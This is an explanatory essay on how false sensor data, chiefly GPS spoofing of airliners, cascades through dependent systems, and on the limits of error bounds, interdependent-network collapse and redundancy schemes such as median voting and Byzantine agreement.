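# Cascading automated decisions and manipulated sensor data

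## How one false signal reaches many systems

A sensor turns something physical, such as a temperature or the arrival time of a radio signal, into data that a machine can act on. In most modern equipment, several machines share this data, and the output of one becomes the input of the next. A dependency is any link through which one system's output, timing or state affects another's decision. A false sensor reading can travel along these dependencies and cause wrong decisions in systems with no direct connection to the sensor, a sequence called a cascade. Cascades are most dangerous in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people, such as aircraft, railway signalling, power grids and medical devices.

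Civil aviation offers an unusually well documented case. Since September 2023, military transmitters near conflict zones have been sending false satellite-navigation signals, and thousands of airliners on ordinary routes have picked them up. The fullest account is the *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) by OPSGROUP, a network of people who work in international flight operations. In all, 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials contributed to it.

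### A counterfeit signal at the receiver

An airliner's GPS receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. It uses those delays to compute the aircraft's position, its velocity and the exact time. The satellites transmit at only about 50 watts, so their signals are faint when they reach the aircraft, and a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them.

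Jamming drowns the signal in noise, so the receiver gets nothing usable. Spoofing feeds the receiver a counterfeit signal that it accepts as real, so it reports a false place, a false altitude and often a false date. Jamming removes availability, the property that data arrive when needed. Spoofing lets data keep arriving but removes their integrity, the property that they accurately reflect what they are meant to report and that nothing has altered them, by accident or on purpose.

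For an aircraft, false data are much worse than missing data. Without GPS, crews can still navigate by inertial instruments and radio beacons, and the functions they lose are few and predictable: the look-ahead terrain warning, the broadcast of the aircraft's position and the protection against overrunning a runway. False GPS data cause far more failures. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), by CANSO, the trade body of air traffic control providers, reports that aviation systems are generally designed to withstand jamming, while the effects of spoofing may be "severe and cascading".

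It also matters whether an error is an unintended fault or a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose the time, place and value that do the most harm. Engineers designed the standard integrity check in GPS receivers to find one faulty satellite among many good ones, so a full set of counterfeit signals that agree with each other will pass it.

The airliner cases fall between fault and attack because someone sends the counterfeit signal deliberately, but to mislead drones, missiles and ships. OPSGROUP found no example of a direct attack on a civil aircraft. Nobody is timing the signal for when an airliner is low and in cloud and a false position would do the most damage. The incidents since 2023 are therefore spillover, and they probably understate what an attacker targeting airliners could achieve, as OPSGROUP also warns.

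### From the receiver to the rest of the aircraft

An aircraft's GPS receiver sends its position, velocity and time over a data bus to other equipment. According to OPSGROUP, at least 16 essential aircraft systems use GPS.

The most important system affected is the flight management system, the computer that holds the planned route, estimates the aircraft's position and guides the autopilot. GPS is only one of its sources of position. Hammack's *Inertial Reference Systems*, an article for the avionics manufacturer Honeywell, describes two rules for choosing among them. Older software follows a fixed ranking, with GPS first, then radio beacons, the inertial instruments, and finally dead reckoning (projecting forward from the last known position). Newer software uses whichever available source has the best accuracy. Neither rule gives much protection against a false GPS signal, because GPS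 heads the fixed ranking and a spoofed receiver can report high integrity and so be selected under the newer rule too.

The false position can also prevent the computer from getting a correct one from ground radio beacons. The computer stores a table of the beacons' locations. Once its estimate of the aircraft's position is far enough off, it rejects good beacons within range as too distant, and it may try to tune others that are out of range. Hammack thinks this explains reports that spoofing had disabled the beacons, which were working normally. In some aircraft, the system quickly falls back to dead reckoning.

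The crew may notice nothing, or they may see a map that no longer matches the real world or an autopilot that turns for no apparent reason. Several crews told OPSGROUP that they had almost landed on the wrong parallel runway. CANSO describes a departure in April 2024 on which the aircraft should have turned left and headed out over water, but instead turned right, towards high terrain and inbound traffic, until a controller steered it clear.

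Inertial reference units use no outside signal, so a false one should not affect them. They calculate position from a known starting point and the aircraft's measured motion, but the result typically drifts by one or two miles for every hour of flight. Since about 2010 manufacturers have supplied hybrid units that use GPS to cancel the drift. This is an example of sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' readings into one estimate of the state of the world. According to Hammack, older hybrids follow a false GPS position at once, while newer ones reject it at first but eventually follow it. Newer flight management software tends to select the hybrid position because it is often the most accurate on board. The false signal then reaches the computer by a second path, so a crew that has deselected GPS must also deselect the hybrid source.

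Accounts have differed on how deeply spoofing corrupts the inertial unit. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) records "apparent IRS failures" (failures of the inertial reference system) among the first twenty or so reports from northern Iraq in September 2023. Hammack maintains that spoofing does not affect the "Pure-IRS" solution, which hybrid units compute without GPS data alongside the blended one. The OPSGROUP workgroup agrees, but its passage on the point repeats Honeywell's wording almost exactly and its acknowledgements thank Hammack, so its agreement should not count as an independent finding.

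Honeywell's argument is still the stronger one, because a radio signal can't alter a calculation that has no radio input. What pilots reported also has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve a corrupted inertial unit. The flight management system displays a "check IRS" message when its own position disagrees with the purely inertial one, and after spoofing, its own position may well be the one that has shifted. The one exception is when an inertial unit takes its starting position from a spoofed receiver while the aircraft is parked, because it then calculates every later position from the wrong place. OPSGROUP notes alignment problems of this sort at Beirut.

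False time spreads separately from false position. GPS continually updates the aircraft clock, and during spoofing clocks have jumped into the past or well into the future. The error spreads to systems that use the clock, such as the controller-pilot data link, which carries clearances and requests as text instead of by voice radio and puts the clock's time on its messages. On one of the two data-link networks in use, the ground computer can reject messages that seem to come from another day and then end the connection. The other network does not compare aircraft time with ground time, and it keeps working with at most a label about delay.

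The enhanced ground proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position with a terrain database. It can fall back on the inertial unit for horizontal position, but it relies on GPS for altitude, and a false altitude can trigger a "pull up" command at cruising height. The basic version of the warning uses a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, so GPS spoofing does not affect it. Some weather radars use GPS position to filter out ground echoes, and they get that position from the terrain computer rather than directly from the GPS receiver. Crews have reported large storm cells directly ahead that did not appear on the radar display, though OPSGROUP says radio interference near the transmitters may explain some of the radar problems.

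Deselecting GPS in the flight management system stops only that system from using GPS. The terrain computer, weather radar and position broadcast keep receiving the false data, and the clock needs a separate setting. OPSGROUP found that many pilots mistakenly believe deselecting GPS switches the receiver off. Crews have no single control that isolates the receiver from everything else, and OPSGROUP lists a redesign to provide one among its longer-term solutions. An aircraft can leave a spoofing area with so many functions degraded that, in OPSGROUP's judgement, no captain would have accepted it for departure.

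### Errors that outlast the spoofing

Spoofing can continue to affect some systems after they leave the area because they have stored false data. Each satellite broadcasts data about its orbit, and the receiver keeps those data in memory until they expire. Spoofing usually introduces false orbital data as well as a false position, and the orbital data are sometimes dated in the future.

OPSGROUP describes a worst case in which an aircraft flies through a spoofed area and its receiver stores false orbits for satellites that are below the horizon. After the aircraft leaves the area, the receiver finds the real satellites overhead, and position and time look right again. An hour or more later, the satellites with false stored orbits begin to rise. Their signals are genuine, but the receiver combines them with the wrong orbits. It keeps the false data because their time stamp makes them look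 newer than the true data. The calculated position gets worse as satellites with correct stored orbits set and more of those with false ones rise.

This probably happens in service, but it has not been proven. OPSGROUP points to flight UAL83 from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, which encountered spoofing early on and then showed a jagged track for the rest of the journey. An inertial system on its own would have drifted smoothly, and a working GPS receiver would not have drifted at all. The pattern fits a receiver that keeps restarting with a mixture of good and bad orbit data. The only sure fix is a full restart that wipes the memory, but most receivers restart "warm" and keep the orbit data. Some receivers have had to go back to the manufacturer.

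The terrain computer can also store false position and altitude data after the GPS receiver has fully recovered, which is why warnings sometimes sound on approach to a destination far from any transmitter. Operators who turn the computer off and on again in flight say that the false warnings stop, but the evidence is anecdotal. Stored errors make the harm harder to limit, because an aircraft's systems may keep using false data long after the false signals end, and the length of exposure can't be used to predict for how long.

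### Beyond the aircraft

Airliners broadcast their position to controllers and to each other. The broadcast position comes only from GPS, even when the aircraft's inertial system also has a good position. An aircraft receiving spoofed GPS signals can therefore appear in the wrong place on controllers' screens and other pilots' displays. Controllers can catch the discrepancy where they also have radar.

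However, radar also depends on GPS. In August 2024, at a control centre near a conflict zone, every target in one sector jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two targets disappeared. CANSO reports that the engineers traced the fault to three of the centre's five radars, which took their time from satellite clocks. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables or misleads several supposedly separate components at once. The centre therefore had fewer than five independent radars. The engineers deselected the radars' satellite antennas and switched to internal clocks, which they synchronise by hand with another time source.

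Harm can also reach aircraft whose own equipment is working properly. In June 2024, in the same region, an aircraft at 37,000 feet climbed without clearance in response to a false terrain warning while another was approaching from the opposite direction at 38,000 feet. The two came closer than the required 1,000 feet of vertical separation. Controllers in that region logged 2,653 interference reports during 2024 and classed 799 of them as spoofing. In 513 cases they had to direct the aircraft because it could not navigate on its own, and 50 aircraft deviated from their clearances.

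The effects extend to airspace that has no signal interference of its own. An aircraft that loses its precise navigation or its data link in the eastern Mediterranean may reach the North Atlantic hours later unable to meet the standard for close spacing. Controllers then have to give it more room, often at a lower, less efficient altitude, and may have to keep nearby aircraft off their best altitudes too. One oceanic sector reported to OPSGROUP that the share of its traffic with GPS failures had risen from 1% in January 2024 to 3% in June.

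GPS interference was part of the chain of events that led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 on 25 December 2024. The aircraft lost GPS on its way to Grozny, then received a false position, a false terrain warning and a shift in its recorded time. Fog made an approach by radio beacon difficult, and the crew turned away after two failed attempts to land. A missile then struck the aircraft and brought it down in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) quotes experts who judge that interference was not the primary cause, but that without it the aircraft would very probably have landed about an hour earlier.

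### How common it is

OPSGROUP estimates that about 300 flights a day were spoofed in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August, with a total of 41,000 from 15 July to 15 August. Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the firm SkAI Data Services derived these figures from the positions that aircraft broadcast. This method misses some cases, so the true number may be higher. CANSO attributes a figure of more than 3,000 incidents a day to the OPSGROUP workgroup, but that figure combines spoofing and jamming. The figure of 1,500 spoofed flights a day is safer to use because it comes from the workgroup's own key findings.

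Official tallies are much lower. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites 36,253 interference events recorded by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation agency, from January 2023 through September 2024. That 21-month total is below the workgroup's estimate for a single month. The two figures count different things, since the official tally covers recorded events and the workgroup's estimate covers flights that analysts inferred from tracking data.

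It is hard to say whether interference has eased since then. Benoit Figuet, the founder of SkAI, told Hunt in April 2026 that it was affecting around 900 flights a day, which is below the 2024 peak if the figure is comparable with his firm's earlier ones. The airlines' association, IATA, stresses growth. Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye is seventh largest aviation market* (2026) quotes its safety director as saying in October 2026 that reported jamming rose by 67% and reported spoofing by 193% between 2023 and 2025. But the present wave began only in September 2023, so that year is a low baseline, and comparing it with 2025 cannot show what happened after the 2024 peak.

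In early 2026, reports of GPS interference fell in Latvia but rose in Finland. The Latvian air traffic provider logged 26 cases in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, but only 73 in January 2026, down from 176 in January 2025, according to Jauns.lv's *Janvārī ievērojami sarucis GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā* (2026). Hunt reports that the Finnish authority received 1,704 reports in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, a higher monthly rate than in 2025.

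The accident record shows no matching surge. IATA (2026) counts 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, fewer than the 54 in 2024 but above the five-year average of 44. Even so, about 70% of the 1,997 flight crew members who answered OPSGROUP's survey rated their concern for flight safety as very high or extreme. Crews, controllers and older instruments may absorb most of the errors, and aviation may also have been fortunate that nobody was targeting it, but accident totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

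### Two questions

Cyprus Mail's *Rising satellite interference highlights need for tech backup in air travel* (2026) reports that IATA now wants operations that use new tools, including artificial intelligence, to remain safe "if the technology is unavailable or compromised". This standard is demanding even for unavailable technology, but engineers can list what stops working and provide for it. Compromised technology is harder to plan for because a false signal's effect on an airliner depends on which software version ranks the sources of position, which data-link network is in use, where the weather radar gets its coordinates and which satellites will rise in two hours.

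A firm assurance under those conditions would require a bound, which is a proven upper limit on harm for a stated set of faults or attacks. For attacks, a bound depends on a threat model, a stated list of what an attacker can and cannot do. The first question is whether anyone can establish such a bound in advance for systems that act on each other's outputs when the data may be false. If nobody can, the second is whether people should still build safety-critical systems on such data, relying on redundancy or separate protections to contain the damage, or refuse until they can assure the data's integrity.

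## Why limits on each part do not limit the whole

Engineers usually prove limits one component at a time. They can show, for example, that a thermometer errs by at most half a degree or that a controller settles after a disturbance. Adding up these limits often does not give a valid limit for the whole installation, even when every component meets its specification, because the harm depends on how the components pass errors to each other.

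### What a bound consists of

To state a bound, an engineer must specify which signals a fault or an attacker can alter, by how much and for how long. The engineer also needs a map of the dependencies, showing which outputs feed which inputs and how strongly. The bound is the worst outcome that any of the specified alterations can produce through those dependencies. It does not cover other alterations, and it cannot be relied on if the map is wrong.

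Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, put this in mathematical form for plants that a computer controls over a network. The operator first chooses a measure of loss, such as how far a water level strays from its target. The impact is the supremum (least upper bound) of that loss over every attack signal that obeys the system's equations and sets off no alarm. A yes-or-no version uses the reachable set, which contains every state an allowed attack can drive the plant into. The plant is secure if this set contains none of the states the operator has marked as dangerous. Exact reachable sets are hard to compute, so analysts often draw an ellipsoid guaranteed to enclose the set. An ellipsoid that avoids the dangerous states proves the plant secure, but a loose one can overlap them when the true set does not, so an overlap does not show whether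 the plant is secure.

The supremum can also be infinite, which means that some attack does unlimited damage in the model without raising an alarm. Anand and colleagues point out that the attack itself need not be unlimited in strength if the plant is unstable. A single assumption in the threat model can determine whether the calculated impact is finite. One measure of impact that they review is infinite for a whole class of systems, but it becomes finite for any stable control loop once analysts cap the attack's total energy. Analyzing the plant cannot establish whether a real attacker would stay within that cap.

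### Guarantees that hold only on conditions

A component's guarantee nearly always depends on its inputs. Assume-guarantee reasoning gives each component a contract that states an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. For example, a controller might keep a vessel within two degrees of its target temperature if the thermometer is accurate to within half a degree. To combine contracts, an engineer checks that each component's guarantee is at least as strong as the next one's assumption. If every guarantee passes this check, the guarantee at the end of the chain holds.

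Now suppose the thermometer is wrong by ten degrees. The controller's contract no longer applies, so the controller has not broken it. But the contract also no longer limits how far the vessel's temperature can stray. Anything that relies on that temperature can no longer rely on its own assumption, so one false reading can void every guarantee downstream. The guarantees of the airliner's navigation computer likewise stopped applying when a spoofed receiver reported high integrity.

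Control theory offers a guarantee that weakens as the input gets worse but does not vanish. It is called input-to-state stability, and Mironchenko (2024) explains it in the tutorial *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*. A system has this property if its deviation from rest never exceeds the sum of two terms. The first depends on where the system started and fades with time. The second is a continuous function, called the gain, of the largest disturbance so far, and it is zero when there is no disturbance. A larger input error therefore allows a larger deviation, but always a finite one.

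Ordinary stability is weaker, and Mironchenko gives a pair of equations that shows how much weaker:

x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂x₁² and x₂′ = −x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the deviations of two systems, and the dash marks a rate of change. Without input from the other, each system returns to zero from any starting point. The effect runs only from x₂ to x₁, so there is no feedback. Yet if both start at 2, solving the equations shows that x₁ grows to infinity in about 0.35 units of time, while x₂ decays toward zero. The guarantee that x₁ returns to zero assumed an input of exactly zero, and x₂ did not shrink fast enough to stop x₁ from growing without limit.

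A chain of input-to-state stable components is also input-to-state stable, as long as no component's output feeds back into an earlier component's input. But most control systems contain such feedback loops.

### Feedback

Two systems that feed into each other can amplify an error even if each one reduces every error it receives. If each passes on 0.8 of any error and a disturbance d enters the first, the second receives 0.8d and sends back 0.64d. The next trip around the loop returns about 0.41d, and so on. The first system's total error is d(1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + ...) = d/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8d.

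If each system passes on 1.1 times the error it receives, every lap multiplies the error by 1.21. The returning error is 6.7d after ten laps and 45d after twenty, and in the linear model it keeps growing without limit. In a real plant something would eventually stop the growth, perhaps a valve reaching the end of its travel, but the model leaves out such physical limits.

| Share of error each system passes on | Loop gain | Final error in the first system |
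|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3d |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.8d |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 10d |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 50d |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | no limit |

The loop gain is the product of the two shares. The small-gain theorem guarantees a finite error whenever the loop gain is below one, but that error can still be large if the gain is close to one. An engineer who estimates the gain at 0.95 when it is really 0.99 understates the final error by a factor of five, and gains in working equipment are seldom known that precisely.

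*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) covers larger networks by collecting the gains of all the links in a matrix. When the gains are simple proportions, the condition is that the matrix's spectral radius must be below one. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which the worst pattern of errors grows with each pass through the network. Suppose three systems each send 0.6 of their error to both of the others. Any two of them alone have a loop gain of 0.36, which is well below one. With all three connected, each receives 0.6 from two neighbours at once, so a shared error grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. Testing every pair separately would not reveal this instability.

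The theorem is conservative because it treats errors as if they always add up. In practice they may partly cancel, so a network that fails the test may still be stable, although this method gives no bound for it.

Contracts are also harder to justify when two systems form a loop, because each system's guarantee assumes the other's, which looks circular. The usual solution is to argue step by step from a correct start, with each system behaving correctly because the other did so a moment earlier. A false reading breaks that argument at one step, and after that neither contract gives any reason to expect a recovery.

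### Thresholds

Many safety decisions depend on whether a reading has reached a trip point. If a pump must stop at a pressure of 100, a reading that is 2 too high stops it when the true pressure is 99 but has no effect when the true pressure is 60.

No gain can describe this behaviour, because close enough to the trip point an error of any size changes the action completely, and a continuous function that starts from zero cannot capture such a jump. A better sensor narrows the band of pressures in which a wrong action is possible but does not eliminate it. Designers often use two trip points, one for stopping and a lower one for restarting, to prevent the pump from switching rapidly on and off, but a small error can then change the action at either one.

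A threshold reduces the possible outcomes to a few. A pump either runs or stops, so an analyst can ignore the size of the error and ask whether the plant could withstand the wrong action. The threshold is harmless if both actions are tolerable, but a system such as a ventilator has no safe default, because wrongly stopping it is as dangerous as wrongly running it.

### Shared inputs and stored state

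It is also hard to tell from per-component limits how errors will add up across many components. For example, 10,000 home batteries might each be allowed to wrongly draw or supply up to 1 kilowatt. If each errs by the full kilowatt in a random direction, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically around 100 kilowatts. If they all act on the same false signal, they err in the same direction and the total is 10,000 kilowatts. Every battery stays within its limit in both cases. For the second case, a calculation that assumed independent errors would be too low by a factor of about 100, and the specification of a single battery would not reveal the mistake.

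Memory has a similar effect over time. If a computer estimates how much is in a tank by adding up readings from a flow meter, and the meter is off by a litre a minute, the estimate will be wrong by 1,440 litres after a day and the error will keep growing. Memory is in effect a feedback loop from a system's past to its present. If the computer keeps 90% of its old estimate at each step, a steady error levels off at ten times its size, by the same arithmetic as before. If it keeps all of its old estimate, the loop gain is one and the error grows without limit. Regular recalibration restores a limit, provided that it uses true data.

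If a system stores errors, as the airliners' receivers did, the effects of an attack can outlast any time limit the threat model places on the attack.

### Links that nobody listed

This arithmetic relies on a map of the dependencies, and any link missing from the map is treated as having a gain of zero. Suppose an engineer has documented that one system passes 0.8 of its error to another and knows of no path back. The proven limit on the first system's error is then d, which is valid only if the map is complete. If there is an unlisted return path with a gain of 0.8, the limit is actually 2.8d, and if its gain is 1.3, there is no limit. The satellite clocks behind the jumping radar targets were an unlisted link of this kind, which engineers traced only afterwards.

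Testing cannot easily make up for a poor map of how systems affect each other, because the number of cases grows too fast. Systems that make n on/off decisions have 2ⁿ joint outcomes. At least 16 aircraft systems use GPS, and counting each only as misled or not gives at least 65,536 combinations. Thirty decisions give over a billion, and sixty would take about 36,000 years to test at a million cases a second. If the sixty decisions fall into six groups of ten that cannot affect each other, 6,144 cases cover everything. But a single undocumented link between two groups would mean that those cases are no longer enough.

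Listing the possible manipulations is no easier than writing down the map. Sensors respond to physical influences that their makers never meant them to measure, so a data sheet does not list everything that can change a reading. In *SoK*, a survey of these weaknesses, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe "virtually infinite combinations" of signals that could compromise a sensor. They also conclude that no common feature of the surrounding system, whether sensor fusion, feedback control or intelligent perception, is a complete defence. Many of the known attacks come from laboratories, and the survey cites doubts about how practical they are elsewhere. Those doubts are a reason to think the attacks less likely, but they do not help to write the list of manipulations that a bound requires.

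### Two networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), a preprint of a 2010 *Nature* paper, models a simplified version of the problem that can be solved exactly. The model pairs a power grid with a communication network. Each power station needs one particular computer to control it, and that computer needs the same station for electricity. The links within each network are random. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to its own network's giant component, the one large connected cluster.

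Failures spread back and forth between the power grid and the communication network. First, some power stations fail at random, and their computers fail with them. These losses cut other stations off from the main cluster of the grid, so those stations stop too, and so do their computers. The communication network has a different layout of links, so it breaks up in different places, which disables computers whose stations were still working. Those stations then fail and the grid fragments further. This repeats until the remaining cluster is connected in both networks or nothing remains.

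The coupled pair is much more fragile than either network alone. A single random network with an average of four links per node keeps some connected core until only 25% of its nodes are left, but two such networks coupled one to one collapse when 61% are left. The single network shrinks gradually to nothing, whereas the coupled pair still has about 31% of all its nodes working just before it collapses and then loses practically all of them at once.

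Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011), in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?*, found a short equation that makes the reason for the jump visible. Let S be the share of the nodes left after the initial failure that belong to the working core, and let z be the average number of links among them. In a single random network, the chance that a node has a link to the core is 1 − e^(−zS), so S must equal that. In the coupled pair a node needs a link to the core in both networks, so the chance is squared:

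S = (1 − e^(−zS))²

When S is small, the single-network expression is close to zS, so a tiny core can sustain itself whenever z is slightly above one. The squared expression is close to (zS)², which is far smaller. With z at 2.4, a core of 1% would support only about 0.06% of the nodes, so it would shrink to nothing. The coupled networks therefore have either a large core or none. At z = 2.46 the core still holds 51% of the remaining nodes, but below that value it disappears.

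Real networks are rarely coupled at every node. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) let only a fraction of the nodes depend on the other network. They found that with weak enough coupling the collapse becomes gradual, although failures still pass back and forth. For random networks with four links per node, the collapse is sudden only if at least half the nodes in each network depend on the other.

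Whether that design rule is usable depends on geography. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, repeated the analysis on square lattices, which, like power grids, link only near neighbours. When the dependent nodes had partners at random places in the other lattice, the dividing line fell to zero, so any coupling led to an abrupt collapse. Son and colleagues had found that in lattices where partners share the same location, the collapse is gradual even with every node coupled, and less sharp than in a single lattice. The distance between partners most likely explains the difference, since a long-range dependency carries local damage to places that were still intact. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015) similarly reports that the collapse is gradual when the links that two networks have in common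 outweigh the ones that they do not.

A more basic objection is that power grids do not fail like this. When a line trips, electricity reroutes over parallel lines, and the next one to overload may be hundreds of miles away. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) simulated power flows on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, coupled it to a communication network and disabled 5% of the nodes at random. More coupling made the grid sturdier, even when power cuts could disable communication nodes, because the control centre could detect overloads and cut supply or demand before they spread. More coupling was worse only in an extreme version of the model, where a generator or load failed the instant its communication node did.

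For power grids, the simulation deserves more weight than the abstract model because it includes how the grid uses its communication links. But in all of these models a node either works or stops, and none includes a node that keeps working while reporting false values. The benefit that Korkali and colleagues found comes from a control centre acting on true measurements. If the measurements were false, the same links would carry the centre's mistaken orders just as quickly. Their result is therefore good evidence about what happens when components stop working, but little evidence about the effects of false data.

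### Why an attacker makes averages useless

The network studies also remove nodes at random, so their results describe typical damage, which is often what matters for faults. In the earlier example, the pump has a trip point of 100. If the true pressure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200, an error of 2 at a random moment makes the pump do the wrong thing about 1% of the time, which an operator could reasonably accept.

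An attacker who can choose when to alter the reading waits until the pressure is 99 and causes the wrong action every time. The 1% figure doesn't apply to this attacker, because it measures how often random errors occur near the trip point. More testing with random errors would only make that figure more precise.

Analysts therefore look for the worst case among all the attacks the threat model permits. Anand and colleagues note that most of the research assumes an adversary who knows the plant, the controller and even the alarm threshold. They accept that real attackers often know less, but defend the assumption as a benchmark. It is also useful in practice because a bound that relies on secrecy no longer holds if the secret leaks, and the operator may not notice.

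A worst-case analysis does not measure likelihood, and an operator with a limited budget needs to know what to fix first. Anand and colleagues describe a partial substitute, counting how many signals an attacker would have to control. In a standard test grid with five generators, an undetectable attack required control of two to six signals, depending on the generator. This count is not a probability, but it ranks the weak points by the effort needed to attack them. Effort is a sounder basis than past frequency, which an attacker can change at will.

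### Where a bound is possible

Despite these obstacles, errors can still be bounded in some systems. An engineer first needs a complete map of the dependencies, which is realistic for a furnace with one owner and a full wiring diagram, but much less so for airspace, where aircraft with different software versions share radars and data links that belong to other organisations. Once the dependencies are mapped, a loop gain below one, with some margin, limits how far errors can grow.

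Physical saturation can impose a limit even when the loop gain is too high. A 2-kilowatt heater delivers at most 2 kilowatt-hours in an hour, whatever false readings its controller receives and however many systems contributed to them. This limit is enough only if the equipment can tolerate full output for as long as the error lasts, in which case the analyst hardly needs to study the data. Saturation in a sensor is less helpful because it limits the reading without making it accurate. Any input beyond the sensor's range produces the maximum reading, whatever the true value, which Xiao and colleagues count as a weakness.

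Contracts become more useful when a monitor checks their assumptions while the system runs and switches to a fallback if an assumption fails. The monitor can test whether a reading is in range, recent, changing at a plausible rate and consistent with other readings, but not whether it is true. The contract must therefore assume only that the input has passed the check, and the engineer has to prove that the system stays safe under the worst false input that would pass. A stricter check makes that worst input less harmful, but it also rejects more genuine readings that are noisy, and each rejection sends the system to its fallback.

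## The case for tolerating bad data through redundancy

Fault-tolerance engineers argue that builders need not wait for guaranteed data, because no component was ever perfect. Wires break, relays stick and thermometers drift, but engineers build reliable machines from them through redundancy, which means using more components than the job needs so that the good ones outweigh the bad. Control theorists have extended the method from faults to attacks. Their case rests partly on experience and partly on proofs that redundancy can bound the error in an estimate.

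### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), treat error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an accident. The "organisms" are circuits, and each component has a constant probability of failure, as Gács (1986) summarises the model. One of von Neumann's building blocks is the majority organ, which takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share.

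If a yes-or-no signal passes through 100 relays in a row and each relay flips it 1% of the time, the output is wrong about 43% of the time. Suppose each relay is replaced with three equally unreliable majority organs, which each output the majority value of their inputs from all three organs in the stage before. A majority of the three final outputs is then wrong only about 3% of the time. With five organs per stage, each taking a majority of five inputs, the error rate drops to about 0.1%. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, state the general result that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero.

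This calculation assumes that the organs fail independently, so it does not cover an attacker who controls two of the three organs in the last stage. To account for attacks, engineers replace the probability of failure with a cap on the number of components that can give false outputs.

### A bound that holds under attack

Suppose a computer reads 2f + 1 sensors that all measure the same temperature, and at most f of the readings are false. The median, which is the middle reading when they are sorted by size, always lies between the lowest and highest genuine readings. If the median were above every genuine reading, then it and the f readings ranked above it would all be false. That would make f + 1 false readings, but there are at most f. The same argument rules out a median below every genuine reading.

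Take five thermometers, three of them genuine, with readings of 20.1, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees. The attacker chooses the other two readings.

| The two false readings | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 95 and 95 | 20.4 | 50.2 |
| −40 and −40 | 20.1 | −3.8 |
| 95 and −40 | 20.3 | 23.2 |
| 20.35 and 20.35 | 20.35 | 20.3 |

An attacker who controls two of the five thermometers can push the mean as far as they like, but the median stays between 20.1 and 20.4. If every genuine thermometer is accurate to within half a degree, so is the median. A controller whose contract assumes that accuracy can therefore still meet its guarantee.

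The attacker can still move the median within the range of genuine readings, and so can control whether a heater shuts off at a threshold in that range, such as 20.35 degrees. The bound no longer holds once the attacker exceeds the cap, because a third false reading of 95 makes the median 95. No other rule could tolerate two false readings with fewer sensors. If two of four thermometers read 20 and the other two read 95, the readings don't show which pair is false.

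When there are more sensors than the minimum, the median wastes information. Ren, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors*, studied m sensors that repeatedly measure a fixed quantity, with q of them under attack. If the sensors are identical, the best method is to average each sensor's readings over time, drop the q highest and q lowest averages, and take the mean of the rest. Best here means that, under the worst attack, the probability of an error above any chosen size falls fastest as readings accumulate. With five sensors and two under attack, this method leaves only the median of the averages.

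### When several computers must agree

The median rule assumes that one computer receives all the readings. Designers often want several computers in case one fails, but a false sensor can then send a different value to each. In the thermometer example, one computer might receive 95 from both false sensors and calculate 20.4, while another receives −40 from both and calculates 20.1. At a trip point of 20.35, the first would shut off the heater and the second would leave it on.

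Computers that all work correctly can exchange the values they received and settle on one list. The problem becomes hard when some of the computers may be faulty too and pass on values they never received. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe it as a story about an army. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but he or some of them may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

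A commander and two lieutenants cannot guarantee this if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims to have heard "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead have sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages either way, so he must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who hears "retreat" from the commander must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

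Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal one has two correct copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three values, so they reach the same decision.

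Surviving m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. Three generals cannot survive one traitor, but if 3m generals were enough for m traitors, three could do it by each playing the parts of m generals. Tolerating two false parties therefore takes seven in all, compared with five sensors for the median. The number of messages grows much faster than the number of parties. With Lamport and colleagues' method, agreeing on one value takes 9 messages among four parties, 156 among seven and 3,609 among ten.

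Lamport and colleagues prove that approximate agreement requires as many generals as exact agreement, even if the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. The thermometers avoid this problem because several genuine sensors measure the same temperature, which keeps the computers' medians close together. A value that comes from only one source doesn't have this protection.

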